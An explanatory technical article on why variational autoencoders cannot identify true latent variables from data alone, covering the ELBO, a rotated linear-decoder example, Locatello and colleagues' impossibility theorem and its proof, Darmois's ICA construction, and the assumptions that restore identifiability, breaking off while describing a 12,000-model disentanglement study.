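# Why variational autoencoders cannot recover the true latent posterior from data alone, and which assumptions restore identifiability

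## What a VAE learns, and what it would mean to recover the true posterior

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network model that describes complicated observations, such as images or patient records, using a much smaller number of hidden quantities called latent variables. One network, the decoder, turns latent variables into observations. Another, the encoder, estimates which latent values could have produced a given observation. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the method for uses including generating artificial data, removing noise from images and finding compact representations of data.

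The problem arises when a VAE is used to learn representations. If one latent coordinate of a VAE trained on photographs of faces follows the angle of the head, this does not in general show that the network has recovered a real cause of the pictures. Unless the modeller restricts the distribution of the latent variables or the form of the decoder, or adds extra information, many different sets of latent variables explain the data equally well, and more data of the same kind do not help to choose among them. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. Since the late 2010s, a series of theorems has established which restrictions restore identifiability, and how completely.

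### The model and its training objective

A VAE rests on an assumption about how the data arose. First, a random process draws a vector of latent variables z from a prior, p(z), which is the distribution of the latents before anyone has seen an observation. Then a function f, the decoder, maps z to a point in the space of observations, and random noise displaces that point a little:

x = f(z) + noise

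The usual prior is the standard normal distribution, in which every coordinate of z is an independent bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The observation x may have thousands of coordinates and z only a handful. Write θ for everything adjustable in this generative part of the model: the weights of the decoder and any free parameters of the prior. Averaging over all possible latent values gives the marginal distribution of the observations,

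p_θ(x) = ∫ p_θ(x|z) p(z) dz

and this is the only part of the model that anyone can compare with data, because a data set contains values of x and never values of z.

Bayes' rule gives the posterior over z for a given x: p_θ(z|x) = p_θ(x|z) p(z) / p_θ(x). When f is a neural network, the integral that defines p_θ(x) has no closed form, so neither does the posterior. A VAE therefore uses a second network, the encoder, which takes x and returns an approximate posterior q(z|x), typically a Gaussian whose mean and variances the encoder computes.

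Both networks train on one objective, the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, derive it in a few lines. Bayes' rule implies that log p_θ(x) = log p_θ(x,z) − log p_θ(z|x) for every value of z. Average both sides over values of z drawn from the encoder, then add and subtract log q(z|x), and the right-hand side separates into two pieces:

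log p_θ(x) = E_q[ log p_θ(x,z) − log q(z|x) ] + KL( q(z|x) || p_θ(z|x) )

The first piece is the ELBO. Moving the second across gives the form that matters most here:

ELBO = log p_θ(x) − KL( q(z|x) || p_θ(z|x) )

The term log p_θ(x) is the log-likelihood, which is high when the model assigns high probability to the observation. The other term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The ELBO therefore never exceeds the log-likelihood, and the gap between them is the encoder's error. Neither the log-likelihood nor this divergence can be computed by itself, but their difference can, because the ELBO also equals E_q[log p_θ(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) || p(z)). The first term here measures how well the decoder reconstructs x, and the second measures how far the encoder's output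 is from the prior. The KL term in the earlier formula instead compares the encoder's output with the posterior given by Bayes' rule.

### Three posteriors

There are three different distributions of z given x. The first is q(z|x), which the encoder outputs. Users usually take its mean as the representation of x, as *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) points out. The second is the model posterior, p_θ(z|x), which exact Bayesian inference would give under the fitted prior and decoder. The third is the true posterior, the distribution of the latent variables given x under the process that generated the data.

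The standard terminology doesn't clearly separate the last two. Kingma and Welling call p_θ(z|x) the "true posterior" in both their 2013 paper and their 2019 introduction, but it is true only relative to the current value of θ. The 2013 paper is otherwise careful about this distinction. It assumes that the data come from unknown true parameters, and it offers inference of z only "for a choice of parameters θ".

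What training can and cannot achieve becomes plain when one averages the objective over all the data. Kingma and Welling show that maximising the ELBO is the same as minimising a sum of two divergences. With unlimited data, and with p_true(x) for the real distribution of observations, the sum is

KL( p_true(x) || p_θ(x) ) + average over x of KL( q(z|x) || p_θ(z|x) )

The first divergence measures how badly the model fits the observations, and the second measures how badly the encoder approximates the model posterior. Perfect training brings both to zero. The true posterior appears in neither, so a VAE can reach the best possible value of its objective, with an encoder that matches the model posterior exactly, even when the model posterior is far from the true one. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) write in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* that after training, "all we know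 is that the marginal distribution over x is meaningful".

In practice, training does not bring the second divergence to zero either. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) reports that on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the ELBO of a VAE with an ordinary Gaussian encoder was 2.8 nats below an estimated log-likelihood of about −90 (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). On a simplified version of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the gap was 52 nats, against an estimated log-likelihood of about −817. Part of the gap arises because no Gaussian with independent coordinates has the shape of the model posterior. The rest, which made up 37 of the 52 nats on the photographs, arises because one network has to produce the approximate posteriors for all observations.

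One of their comparisons bears on the meaning of the latents as well as the accuracy of the encoder. They trained two VAEs on the digits, one with the ordinary Gaussian encoder and one with a more flexible encoder, and the estimated log-likelihoods were close, at −89.8 and −88.9. They then fitted the best ordinary Gaussian to the model posteriors of each. The gap was 1.4 nats for the first VAE and almost 25 for the second. The fits to the data are not identical, so this doesn't strictly prove anything about identifiability, but two decoders with nearly the same distribution of images had model posteriors of very different shape.

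### A worked example

We can work out the problem exactly when the decoder is linear. Let z have two coordinates with a standard normal prior, and let x = Wz + noise, where W is a 2 × 2 matrix and the noise has variance 1 in each direction. This is the model behind probabilistic principal component analysis. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) uses it to study VAEs because every quantity has a closed form. The observations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance WWᵀ + I. The model posterior is normal with mean (WᵀW + I)⁻¹Wᵀx and covariance (WᵀW + I)⁻¹.

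If W = diag(2, 1), the first observed variable is twice the first latent plus noise, and the second is the second latent plus noise. The data covariance WWᵀ + I is diag(5, 2). The matrix WᵀW + I is also diag(5, 2), so the posterior variances are 1/5 = 0.2 and 1/2 = 0.5. For an observation x = (3, 2), the posterior mean is (2 × 3/5, 1 × 2/2) = (1.2, 1.0).

Now rotate the latent space by 45 degrees and build a new decoder that first undoes the rotation and then applies W. The new latents are z′ = Rz, with R the rotation matrix, and the new decoder matrix is W′ = WRᵀ, or in numbers

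x₁ = 1.41 z′₁ + 1.41 z′₂ + noise
x₂ = −0.71 z′₁ + 0.71 z′₂ + noise

A standard normal distribution is rotationally symmetric, so z′ has the same prior as z. The covariance of the observations is W′W′ᵀ + I = WRᵀRWᵀ + I, which is again diag(5, 2) because RᵀR is the identity. The two models therefore assign the same probability density to every possible observation. For example, the log-likelihood of x = (3, 2) is −4.89 under both, and their total log-likelihoods would still be equal after a million more observations.

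The two models' posteriors differ. The rotated model has posterior mean (0.14, 1.56), and its covariance matrix has 0.35 on the diagonal and −0.15 off it, so the two latents, which were independent given x in the original model, are now correlated. Suppose the first latent stood for the severity of an illness. One analyst would report that a patient is 1.2 standard deviations above average and the other that the patient is barely above average, though both would have done exact Bayesian inference in a model that fits perfectly. They would also disagree about interventions. Raising the first latent by one unit adds 2 to x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged in the original model, but adds 1.41 to x₁ and subtracts 0.71 from x₂ in the rotated one.

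Any other angle would work as well as 45 degrees. Lucas and colleagues write the best-fitting W with an arbitrary rotation matrix as its last factor, so there are infinitely many solutions. (An encoder restricted to independent coordinates can match the first posterior but not the second, so the ELBO differs between them even though the likelihood does not.) The same problem arises with nonlinear decoders. Khemakhem and colleagues observe that one can rotate any spherical Gaussian prior and absorb the rotation into the decoder's first operation, which leaves p_θ(x) unchanged but changes p_θ(z|x).

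### Identifiability

In statistics, a model is a set of parameter values together with a rule that assigns a probability distribution to each of them. The model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions of the observations. Here the parameter is the pair of prior and decoder, and two pairs that give the same distribution of x are observationally equivalent. The two linear models above are observationally equivalent, so the family that contains them is not identifiable.

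Khemakhem and colleagues explain that if p_θ(x) = p_true(x) forces θ to equal the true parameters, then a model that matches the data distribution also has the true joint distribution of x and z, and hence the true prior and posterior. For the encoder's output to be the true posterior, the real process must lie inside the chosen model family, the model must fit the data distribution exactly, the encoder must match the model posterior, and the family must be identifiable. Larger data sets, bigger networks and better optimisation can improve the fit and the encoder, but identifiability depends only on the choice of family. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent Representation for Multivariate Time Series with Structural Dynamics* (2026) concludes that the encoder can take any richer input without affecting an identifiability theorem, since the theorem concerns the generative model.

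All this assumes that a true posterior exists. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, note that a researcher who talks of recovering true latents assumes that those latents are objectively real and that the model family contains the real process. This is easy to accept for the position of an object in a rendered image, but it is a substantive claim for "socioeconomic status" or "severity".

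Strict identifiability is usually too strong a requirement, so theorists work with a weaker version. A model is identifiable up to a class of maps if any two observationally equivalent models differ only by a map of that class applied to the latent variables. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) defines the affine case. If (P, f) and (P′, f′) produce the same distribution of x, there must be an invertible affine map h(z) = Az + b such that P′ is the distribution of h(z) when z follows P, and f′ = f ∘ h⁻¹. The model posterior is then the true posterior transformed by h, so a true posterior with mean m and covariance Σ becomes one with mean Am + b and covariance AΣAᵀ, as with the rotation in the example.

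The remaining maps depend on what the modeller has fixed. In the linear example, the prior is fixed as a standard normal. Stretching a latent coordinate would change it, so only rotations and reflections remain. If the prior is left free, all the other invertible affine maps are possible again. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, show that in models that combine the latents linearly, the latents can be shifted and mixed in any invertible way without changing the distribution of the observations, as long as the intercepts and coefficients are adjusted to match. They then require the latents to have mean 0 and identity covariance, which removes everything except rotations. This requirement is a convention for choosing among equivalent models and gives no information about the latents' real units.

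### What a user can still do

Recent papers state their identifiability results by naming the class of maps between latent representations that their assumptions do not rule out. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) lists permutations, component-wise transformations and affine maps as typical classes. The main grades of identifiability, from strongest to weakest, are these.

| Fitted latents equal the true ones up to | What remains usable | What is lost |
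|---|---|---|
| nothing (exact recovery) | every use of the latents, including reading off their values | nothing |
| permutation and scaling, usually with a shift | varying one true factor at a time; testing whether factors are independent; ranking observations along a factor, up to a flip | the names, signs, units and zero points of the factors |
| an invertible affine map | linear prediction from all coordinates together; straight lines; Gaussian clusters, which stay Gaussian | the meaning of any single coordinate; distances and angles; independence between coordinates |
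| an arbitrary invertible map | whether two observations share the same latent value; conditioning on all the latents at once; prediction with a sufficiently flexible method | straight lines, cluster shapes and everything lost above |

Component-wise transformations are hard to place in this order. They keep the factors separate, as permutation and scaling do, but may stretch each axis unevenly, so that equal steps along a coordinate no longer correspond to equal steps in the underlying factor. Khemakhem and colleagues judge that this "may be inconsequential in many applications". It is inconsequential for ranking, but it matters a good deal for estimating the size of an effect.

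Xi and Bloem-Reddy turn the idea behind the table into a criterion. They call a task, meaning any computation that uses the fitted model and the inferred latents, identifiable if it gives the same answer for all observationally equivalent models. If only rotations remain ambiguous, the distance between two patients in latent space is identifiable, because rotations preserve distance. Generating a counterfactual record by shifting one coordinate is not identifiable, as the two decoders in the example showed. A weak theorem can therefore be enough for a practitioner if the ambiguity it leaves does not affect the calculation at hand. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) gives an example from causal estimation, where recovery up to an affine map yields neither disentangled latents (each following one true factor) nor a preferred coordinate system, but suffices for the particular bias-adjusted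 quantity of interest. If the treatment or the outcome were itself a latent known only up to an unknown recoding, the average treatment effect would in general remain undetermined without further information to set the scale.

Ambiguity can also shrink without disappearing. Cui and Xu study p yes-or-no variables, such as answers to test questions, where the probability of each "yes" is a fixed S-shaped function of a linear combination of the latents and the latent distribution is free. Exact identifiability fails for almost every parameter value, because a change in the latent distribution can offset any sufficiently small change in the parameters. But as p grows, the distance between equivalent parameters goes to zero faster than any power of 1/p, a property they call asymptotic identifiability. This should reassure anyone who fits long questionnaires, but it carries over to VAEs only in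 part, because the distance ignores rotations of the latents and a deep network is a far more complex decoder than a fixed curve applied to a linear combination.

### Posterior collapse and inductive bias

Posterior collapse occurs when a latent coordinate's posterior equals its prior, so that the coordinate carries no information about x. In the linear example, the second latent would collapse if the second column of W were zero, because its posterior would then have mean 0 and variance 1 for every observation. Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, prove that the latents collapse exactly when the likelihood of the data does not depend on them, and that this can occur even with exact inference. They call this condition "latent variable non-identifiability", which is a confusing name here because a model without it can still be non-identifiable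 in the sense defined above. For example, neither of the two rotated models has a collapsed latent, but the data cannot distinguish between them.

An inductive bias is any assumption, built in or accidental, that makes a method favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Examples include the choice of prior, the decoder's architecture, the shape of the encoder's Gaussian and the optimiser's behaviour. Locatello and colleagues prove that unsupervised recovery of separate factors is impossible for arbitrary generative models, and conclude that inductive biases are necessary on both the method and the data. A bias in the method makes training settle on a particular set of latents, but those latents are the true ones only if the process that generated the data has a matching structure.

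## The argument that data alone cannot select the latent variables

The linear example relied on the rotational symmetry of the normal distribution, but the problem remains with less symmetrical priors, such as one that is uniform on a square. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that every prior with independent coordinates allows infinitely many changes of latent variables that leave the prior unchanged and can mix every latent with every other.

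### The theorem

Their Theorem 1 concerns a vector z of d latent variables, with d greater than 1. It allows any distribution whose density factorises, p(z) = p(z₁) p(z₂) … p(z_d), which means that the coordinates are independent. The support of z is the region where z can fall, and a bijection from the support to itself pairs each of its points with exactly one point of the same region. The theorem states that there is an infinite family of such bijections h with two properties:

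- P(h(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for every u in the support, so h(z) has the same distribution as z.
- ∂hᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere, so a small change in any one coordinate of z changes every coordinate of h(z). ("Almost everywhere" permits exceptions on a set of probability zero.)

A bijection with the first property is prior-preserving. Many such maps are harmless because each new latent still depends on only one old latent. Examples are swapping two latents that have the same distribution and flipping the sign of a latent whose distribution is symmetric about zero. The second property excludes these maps. When it holds, Locatello and colleagues call z and h(z) "completely entangled".

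### The proof

The idea is to transform any prior into a normal distribution, rotate it, and then reverse the first transformation. Fᵢ denotes the distribution function of the i-th latent, so Fᵢ(v) is the probability that zᵢ is at most v, and Φ denotes the distribution function of the standard normal.

1. Replace each latent by uᵢ = Fᵢ(zᵢ). A variable put through its own distribution function becomes uniform between 0 and 1, and the coordinates stay independent because each one changes separately.
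2. Replace each uniform by wᵢ = Φ⁻¹(uᵢ). The vector w now follows a standard normal distribution.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix A with no zero entries, y = Aw. The covariance of y is AAᵀ = I, so y is again standard normal.
4. Undo the first two steps, with zᵢ′ = Fᵢ⁻¹(Φ(yᵢ)). Since y has the same distribution as w, z′ has the same distribution as z.

The whole map is h(z) = F⁻¹(Φ(A Φ⁻¹(F(z)))). Every step is a bijection, so h is too. Every step except multiplication by A acts on each coordinate separately and has non-zero slopes, so by the chain rule ∂hᵢ/∂zⱼ equals Aᵢⱼ times non-zero factors. Since no entry of A is zero, every partial derivative of h is non-zero.

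To construct the matrices, the proof takes a unit vector v and sets A = I − 2vvᵀ, the Householder transformation that reflects space in the plane perpendicular to v. The diagonal entries are 1 − 2vᵢ² and the others are −2vᵢvⱼ, so none is zero as long as no vᵢ² equals 0 or 1/2. If v₁² = α and the other squared coordinates share the remaining 1 − α equally, each α between 0 and 0.5 gives a different matrix, and hence a different h. In three dimensions, α = 1/3 gives a matrix with 1/3 on the diagonal and −2/3 everywhere else.

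### Two uniform latents

Take two independent latents, each uniform between 0 and 1. They could be percentiles, with z₁ the severity of a patient's illness and z₂ the patient's age. Step 1 changes nothing here because the latents are already uniform. For A, use a rotation by 45 degrees, whose entries are all 0.71 or −0.71. The new latents are then

z₁′ = Φ(0.71 w₁ − 0.71 w₂) and z₂′ = Φ(0.71 w₁ + 0.71 w₂), with wᵢ = Φ⁻¹(zᵢ).

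| Original latents z | Normal scores w | Scores after rotation | New latents z′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0, 1.28) | (−0.91, 0.91) | (0.18, 0.82) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.28, 1.28) | (0, 1.81) | (0.50, 0.97) |

The centre of the square stays where it is. If severity rises from the median to the 90th percentile in a patient of median age, both new latents, z₁′ and z₂′, rise from 0.50 to 0.82. In a patient at the 90th percentile of age, the same change in severity raises z₁′ from 0.18 to 0.50 and z₂′ only from 0.82 to 0.97. Conversely, raising z₁′ from 0.50 to 0.82 while z₂′ stays at 0.50 raises severity from 0.50 to 0.74 and lowers age from 0.50 to 0.26.

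The new latents are still uniform. At (0.9, 0.5), the partial derivatives of z₁′ are 1.07 and −0.47, and those of z₂′ are 1.07 and 0.47. The determinant of the Jacobian is 2 × 1.07 × 0.47, which is 1 up to rounding, so h stretches and shears a small patch around the point without changing its area. The same holds at every other point because the density of a standard normal depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation does not change.

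### What happens to the posterior

So far the argument has involved only the prior. To get two models of the same data, attach a decoder. In the original model, z comes from the prior and the decoder gives p(x|z). The rival model draws z′ from the same prior, computes h⁻¹(z′), and passes the result to the original decoder, so that p′(x|z′) = p(x|h⁻¹(z′)). Because h preserves the prior, h⁻¹(z′) has the same distribution as z. The original decoder therefore receives the same mix of inputs in both models, and

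p′(x) = ∫ p(x|h⁻¹(z′)) p(z′) dz′ = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz = p(x)

for every x. The noise in the observations makes no difference, since the change takes place before the decoder acts. Bayes' rule then gives the rival posterior:

p′(z′|x) = p(x|h⁻¹(z′)) p(z′) / p(x)

The rival model's posterior given x is the distribution of h(z) when z follows the original posterior p(z|x), so it assigns to a region B the probability that the original posterior assigns to h⁻¹(B).

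Suppose that a medical record fixes severity at 0.9 and carries no information about age. Under the original model, z₁ is exactly 0.9 and z₂ is uniform. Under the rival model, the posterior lies along a curve from the corner (1, 0) through (0.97, 0.50), (0.82, 0.82) and (0.50, 0.97) to the corner (0, 1). Both new latents are uncertain, and either one determines the other. The map h sends the original posterior mean, (0.9, 0.5), to (0.82, 0.82), but the rival's posterior mean is (0.77, 0.77). If h were affine, a user who knew it could convert one posterior mean into the other, but here the user would also need the whole posterior.

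No method can guarantee a disentangled representation from the data alone. Suppose a method returns a representation in which each coordinate follows exactly one coordinate of z. If z generated the data, the method has succeeded. If z′ = h(z) generated them, every true factor affects every coordinate of the representation, and the method has failed. The data have the same distribution in both cases, so the method cannot distinguish them and must be wrong in at least one. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress that this holds even with infinite data. They contrast it with supervised learning, where a method as simple as k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar labelled examples, reaches the right answer as the data set grows.

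### Darmois, Hyvärinen and Pajunen

The core of the argument is much older than VAEs. It comes from independent component analysis (ICA), a branch of statistics that tries to recover independent source signals from mixtures of them, such as individual voices at a party from microphones that each record several voices at once. When the mixing is linear and the sources are not Gaussian, ICA can recover them. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, credit the proof to Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s. In the early 1950s, Darmois also gave the construction that shows why the same approach fails when the mixing can be any nonlinear function.

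*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) sets out his recipe for observed variables x₁, x₂, …, xₙ with any joint density. Applying the distribution function of the first variable to x₁ gives y₁. Applying the conditional distribution function of the second variable given x₁ to x₂ gives y₂, the probability that the second variable falls below x₂ when the first equals x₁. Each later variable is transformed in the same way, conditioning on all those before it. Each new y is uniform whatever values the earlier variables took, so it is independent of them. The recipe therefore produces independent "sources" from any data, even if the true sources were not independent.

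A small example shows that such sources need not be the true ones. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent standard normal sources, and observe x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = s₁ + s₂. For the observation (1, 2), both sources equal 1, which is the 84th percentile. Starting from x₁, the recipe gives (0.84, 0.84), which is correct. Starting from x₂, it gives (0.92, 0.50), where 0.92 is the percentile of the sum of both sources. Over many observations, both orders produce independent uniform variables, so independence alone would let an analyst call any observed variable a source.

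Hyvärinen and Pajunen turned this into a general result in 1999. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, 2001) compares the procedure to Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which builds perpendicular vectors one at a time by removing from each new vector the part that the earlier ones already cover. The book also shows that the solution is far from unique, because applying any linear transformation to x first gives a different set of independent components, which in general no simple transformation turns into the original set.

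Locatello and colleagues claim that the main novelty of their 2019 result, Theorem 1, is an explicit construction of two latent spaces that are completely entangled with each other. This is stronger than non-uniqueness alone, which leaves open the possibility that the alternatives differ only mildly. The theorem also fits VAEs better than Darmois's recipe, which yields one component for every observed variable, whereas a VAE may explain thousands of pixels with ten latents. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023) points out that the recipe does not directly give a rival solution when the numbers of latents and observed variables differ, and applies it to a rotated version of the latent distribution instead. Theorem 1 avoids this problem because it works entirely in the latent space.

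### Is the result obvious?

The authors grant part of this objection. Their summary of contributions includes the words "perhaps unsurprisingly", and they write that the result may not surprise readers who know causality or ICA. Infinitely many generative models always share the same distribution of x, so the data cannot identify which of them is causal. Anyone who understood the 1999 paper could have predicted this conclusion.

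The theorem was aimed at the leading methods for unsupervised disentanglement in 2019, which were VAEs with an extra penalty. Most of the penalties pushed the aggregated posterior, which is the encoder's output averaged over all the data, towards a distribution with independent coordinates, in the hope that these coordinates would be the true factors. If the encoder matches the model posterior exactly, the aggregated posterior equals the prior in the original model, and also in the rival model because h preserves the prior. The prior has independent coordinates, so a penalty on dependence between the coordinates is zero for both a perfectly disentangled representation and a completely entangled one. The ICA literature already contained everything needed to see this, but researchers working on disentanglement had largely not used it, and Khemakhem and colleagues complain that their methods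 came with no proof of identifiability.

Another version of the objection is that the theorem is true but irrelevant, because real data do not come from "arbitrary" generative models. Locatello and colleagues accept that the theorem ignores any structure in real data, and that training may happen to find the true latents. They ran a large experiment with existing methods to test whether it does. The theorem shows only that if training finds the true latents, something other than the distribution of x selected them.

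### Does the prior have to factorise?

Theorem 1 assumes independent latents, and a footnote adds that its authors expect a similar result for other priors. The expanded journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), still has the footnote, but Khemakhem and colleagues had by then proved that a model with any unconditional prior is unidentifiable. (An unconditional prior is one that does not depend on any further observed quantity.)

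Darmois's recipe, applied to the latents instead of the observations, shows why. It turns a vector z with correlated coordinates into independent uniforms, which are then mapped to standard normals and rotated. Inverting the first two steps restores the original correlated distribution, so the full map is again a bijection that preserves the prior. Some of its partial derivatives may be zero for a particular rotation, so complete entanglement needs a separate check, but non-identifiability does not depend on that. Gresele and colleagues conclude more generally that no unconditional prior is enough for identifiability when the observations are independent.

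A more realistic unconditional prior, such as a Gaussian mixture, therefore cannot restore identifiability unless the modeller also restricts the decoder. Even perfect knowledge of the true prior from an external source would not distinguish the original model from the rival in the proof, because both use the same prior. If the prior is unknown, there is more ambiguity, because applying a separate invertible transformation to each latent keeps the latents independent and changes only their individual distributions.

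The condition d > 1 is needed because entanglement requires at least two variables. With a single latent whose support is an interval, the only continuous bijections that preserve the prior are the identity and the flip that exchanges low percentiles for high ones. Discontinuous ones also exist. For example, swapping the two halves of the interval from 0 to 1 preserves a uniform distribution.

### Does the decoder family have to contain the rival?

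The rival model requires the compensated decoder f ∘ h⁻¹, which undoes h and then applies the original decoder f. If the modeller has ruled out that function in advance, the rival is outside the model family, and its equally good fit to the data does not undermine identifiability.

The condition holds exactly for a standard VAE, whose default prior, a standard normal, is the worst choice in this respect. With this prior, steps 1, 2 and 4 of the proof do nothing, so h is just multiplication by A, which the decoder's first layer can absorb as in the linear example.

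With a uniform prior, the map h contains the curved functions Φ and Φ⁻¹. A network with ReLU activations, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, computes a function that is affine on each of many regions. Such a network generally cannot reproduce f ∘ h⁻¹ exactly, in which case the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. However, a large enough network can come very close, and a finite data set may not reveal the difference. Locatello and colleagues assume a family without these limits when they refer to "arbitrary generative models".

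### Why the bias must match the data

A method's inductive biases determine which latents it finds, but not whether those latents are the true ones. When a patient's record fixes severity but leaves age open, an encoder with independent coordinates can match the original model's posterior but not the rival's curved posterior. For such records the ELBO therefore favours the original model, as it favoured one of the two linear models, and a VAE will tend to find severity and age.

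Now suppose instead that z₁′ and z₂′ were the real causes, and the body combined them through h⁻¹ to produce what a doctor would call severity and age. The data would be the same and the ELBO would favour the same solution, so the VAE would again return severity and age. This time it would be wrong, with the same confidence and an equally good fit. This is why Locatello and colleagues ask for a bias in the data as well as in the method. A bias in the data is a claim about the world, which a modeller can only defend using knowledge from outside the data.

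Gresele and colleagues start from a principle used in causal inference, that the separate parts of a causal process do not carry information about one another. The rival decoder f ∘ h⁻¹ seems to violate this principle because h depends on the prior, so the mixing would have to be matched to the distribution of the sources. An existing criterion formalises the principle in the most obvious way, by requiring that the places where the decoder expands volume be unrelated to the places where the prior puts its mass. But every decoder meets this requirement if the prior is uniform, and Darmois's construction always produces uniform sources, so the criterion does not rule out its false solutions.

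The replacement criterion requires the influences of the separate sources on the output, given by the columns of the decoder's matrix of partial derivatives, to be perpendicular to one another. In the example with two uniform latents, let the original decoder be x = z. Its columns are perpendicular and have length 1. At the point z′ = (0.82, 0.82), the rival's columns are about (0.47, −1.07) and (0.47, 1.07), and the product of their lengths is 1.36, whereas perpendicular columns would give 1. The criterion therefore rejects the rival. In the party example, using this criterion amounts to assuming that nobody seated the speakers with the microphones or one another in mind. If somebody did, the criterion may select the wrong voices. Rejecting the known rivals also does not prove that no others remain.

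### Where a restriction can block the argument

A map h gives a rival model only if it carries the prior to a prior that the family allows and f ∘ h⁻¹ is a decoder that the family allows. The h of Theorem 1 meets the first condition by construction, whatever the prior. If the prior is unconditional, the argument can therefore fail only when the family contains f but not f ∘ h⁻¹. To prove identifiability, one has to show that only harmless maps, such as permutations and scalings, meet both conditions.

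Linear ICA shows how the two tests work together. If the decoder must be an invertible linear map, f and f ∘ h⁻¹ are both allowed only if h is linear, which eliminates the curved map of the uniform example but not rotations of the latents. A rotation by 45 degrees turns the square that the two uniform latents fill into a diamond, where one coordinate can take an extreme value only if the other is near the middle. The coordinates are no longer independent, so this rotation fails the first test. Only the symmetries of the square pass both tests, and they only swap the latents or reverse their direction. With a Gaussian prior, all rotations pass both tests. A uniform prior with a linear decoder therefore identifies the latents up to swaps and reversals, while a uniform prior with an unrestricted decoder does not, and neither does a Gaussian prior with a linear decoder.

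This is an instance of a general theorem that independent sources are identifiable up to order and scale if the decoder is linear and at most one source is Gaussian. VAEs also have observation noise. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves that the result still holds under Gaussian noise with any covariance if the columns of the mixing matrix are linearly independent and no source contains an independent Gaussian part. Uniform sources qualify because a variable with a bounded range cannot have such a part.

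An argument by Lin, reported in Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja's textbook, also shows why linearity helps, by counting the equations that come from the second derivatives of the log-density. At any one data point, the independence of n sources gives n(n − 1)/2 equations for the n² entries of the mixing matrix, which is too few. If the mixing is linear, the matrix is the same at every point, and the equations from two different points together determine it up to scale. Under nonlinear mixing, each point has its own matrix, so adding points never gives enough equations. The argument fails for Gaussian sources even when the mixing is linear, because the second derivatives of a Gaussian log-density are the same at every point and a second point adds no new equations.

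Some classes of decoder are more general than linear ones but still restricted. If each observed variable is a linear mixture of the sources followed by its own invertible distortion, as with a nonlinear sensor, the sources are generally recoverable up to the same ambiguities as in the linear case. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that for two sources and a decoder that preserves angles, the solution is unique up to a rotation, given some further assumptions. Piecewise affine decoders with Gaussian mixture priors are another intermediate case, and are much closer to the networks people train. A modeller who does not want to restrict the decoder can instead observe an extra variable along with x, such as a label or a time index, on which the distribution of the latents depends. This makes the first test harder to pass, because the same map h must preserve that distribution for every value of the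 extra variable, and the h of Theorem 1 preserves only one.

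## What 12,000 trained models showed about unsupervised disentanglement

Locatello and colleagues tested whether ordinary training finds the true latents despite the impossibility theorem. They trained more than 12,000 models on image datasets with known factors of variation, using only the images, and then compared the encoders' outputs, or codes, with the factors.

### How the study worked

The study trained 12,600 models, one for every combination of six VAE variants, six regularisation strengths, seven data sets and 50 random seeds. Each variant either changes the role of the KL term in the ELBO or adds a penalty. The seed determines the initial weights and the random draws during training, so two runs that differ only in their seed have the same objective and data source.

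| Variant | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| β-VAE | the KL term, multiplied by a factor β between 1 and 16; a larger β leaves less room for information about the image in the code |
| AnnealedVAE | any gap between the KL term and a target that rises during training, so that the code can take up one factor after another |
| FactorVAE | the total correlation of sampled codes, estimated with an extra network |
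| β-TCVAE | the same total correlation, estimated with a formula on each batch of images |
| DIP-VAE-I | correlations between the coordinates of the encoder's mean, and variances other than 1 |
| DIP-VAE-II | the same, for codes sampled from the encoder |

The total correlation is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the coordinates and the product of their marginal distributions, so it is zero when the coordinates are independent. A β-VAE with β = 1 is an ordinary VAE. All the models used the same network architecture, had ten latents and trained for 300,000 steps, so the differences between models on the same data came from the objective, the regularization strength and the random seed.

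Four of the data sets were existing benchmarks: dSprites (simple white shapes that vary in size, angle and position), Cars3D, SmallNORB (photographs of toys) and Shapes3D (coloured objects in a plain room). The other three were new versions of dSprites with random colours, noisy backgrounds or backgrounds cut from Edvard Munch's *The Scream*.

The study used six metrics because no single definition of disentanglement was widely accepted. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores hold one factor fixed in a batch of images, vary the others, and test whether a simple classifier can identify the fixed factor from the codes. The mutual information gap (MIG) measures how much more information the best latent carries about a factor than the second best, divided by the factor's entropy and averaged over factors. If one latent carries 80% of the information about head angle and the next best carries 10%, that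 factor contributes 0.7. In the linear example, the model rotated by 45 degrees would score 0, because its two latents carry equal information about each original one. The SAP score is a similar gap in prediction error. DCI Disentanglement and Modularity measure whether each latent relates to a single factor.

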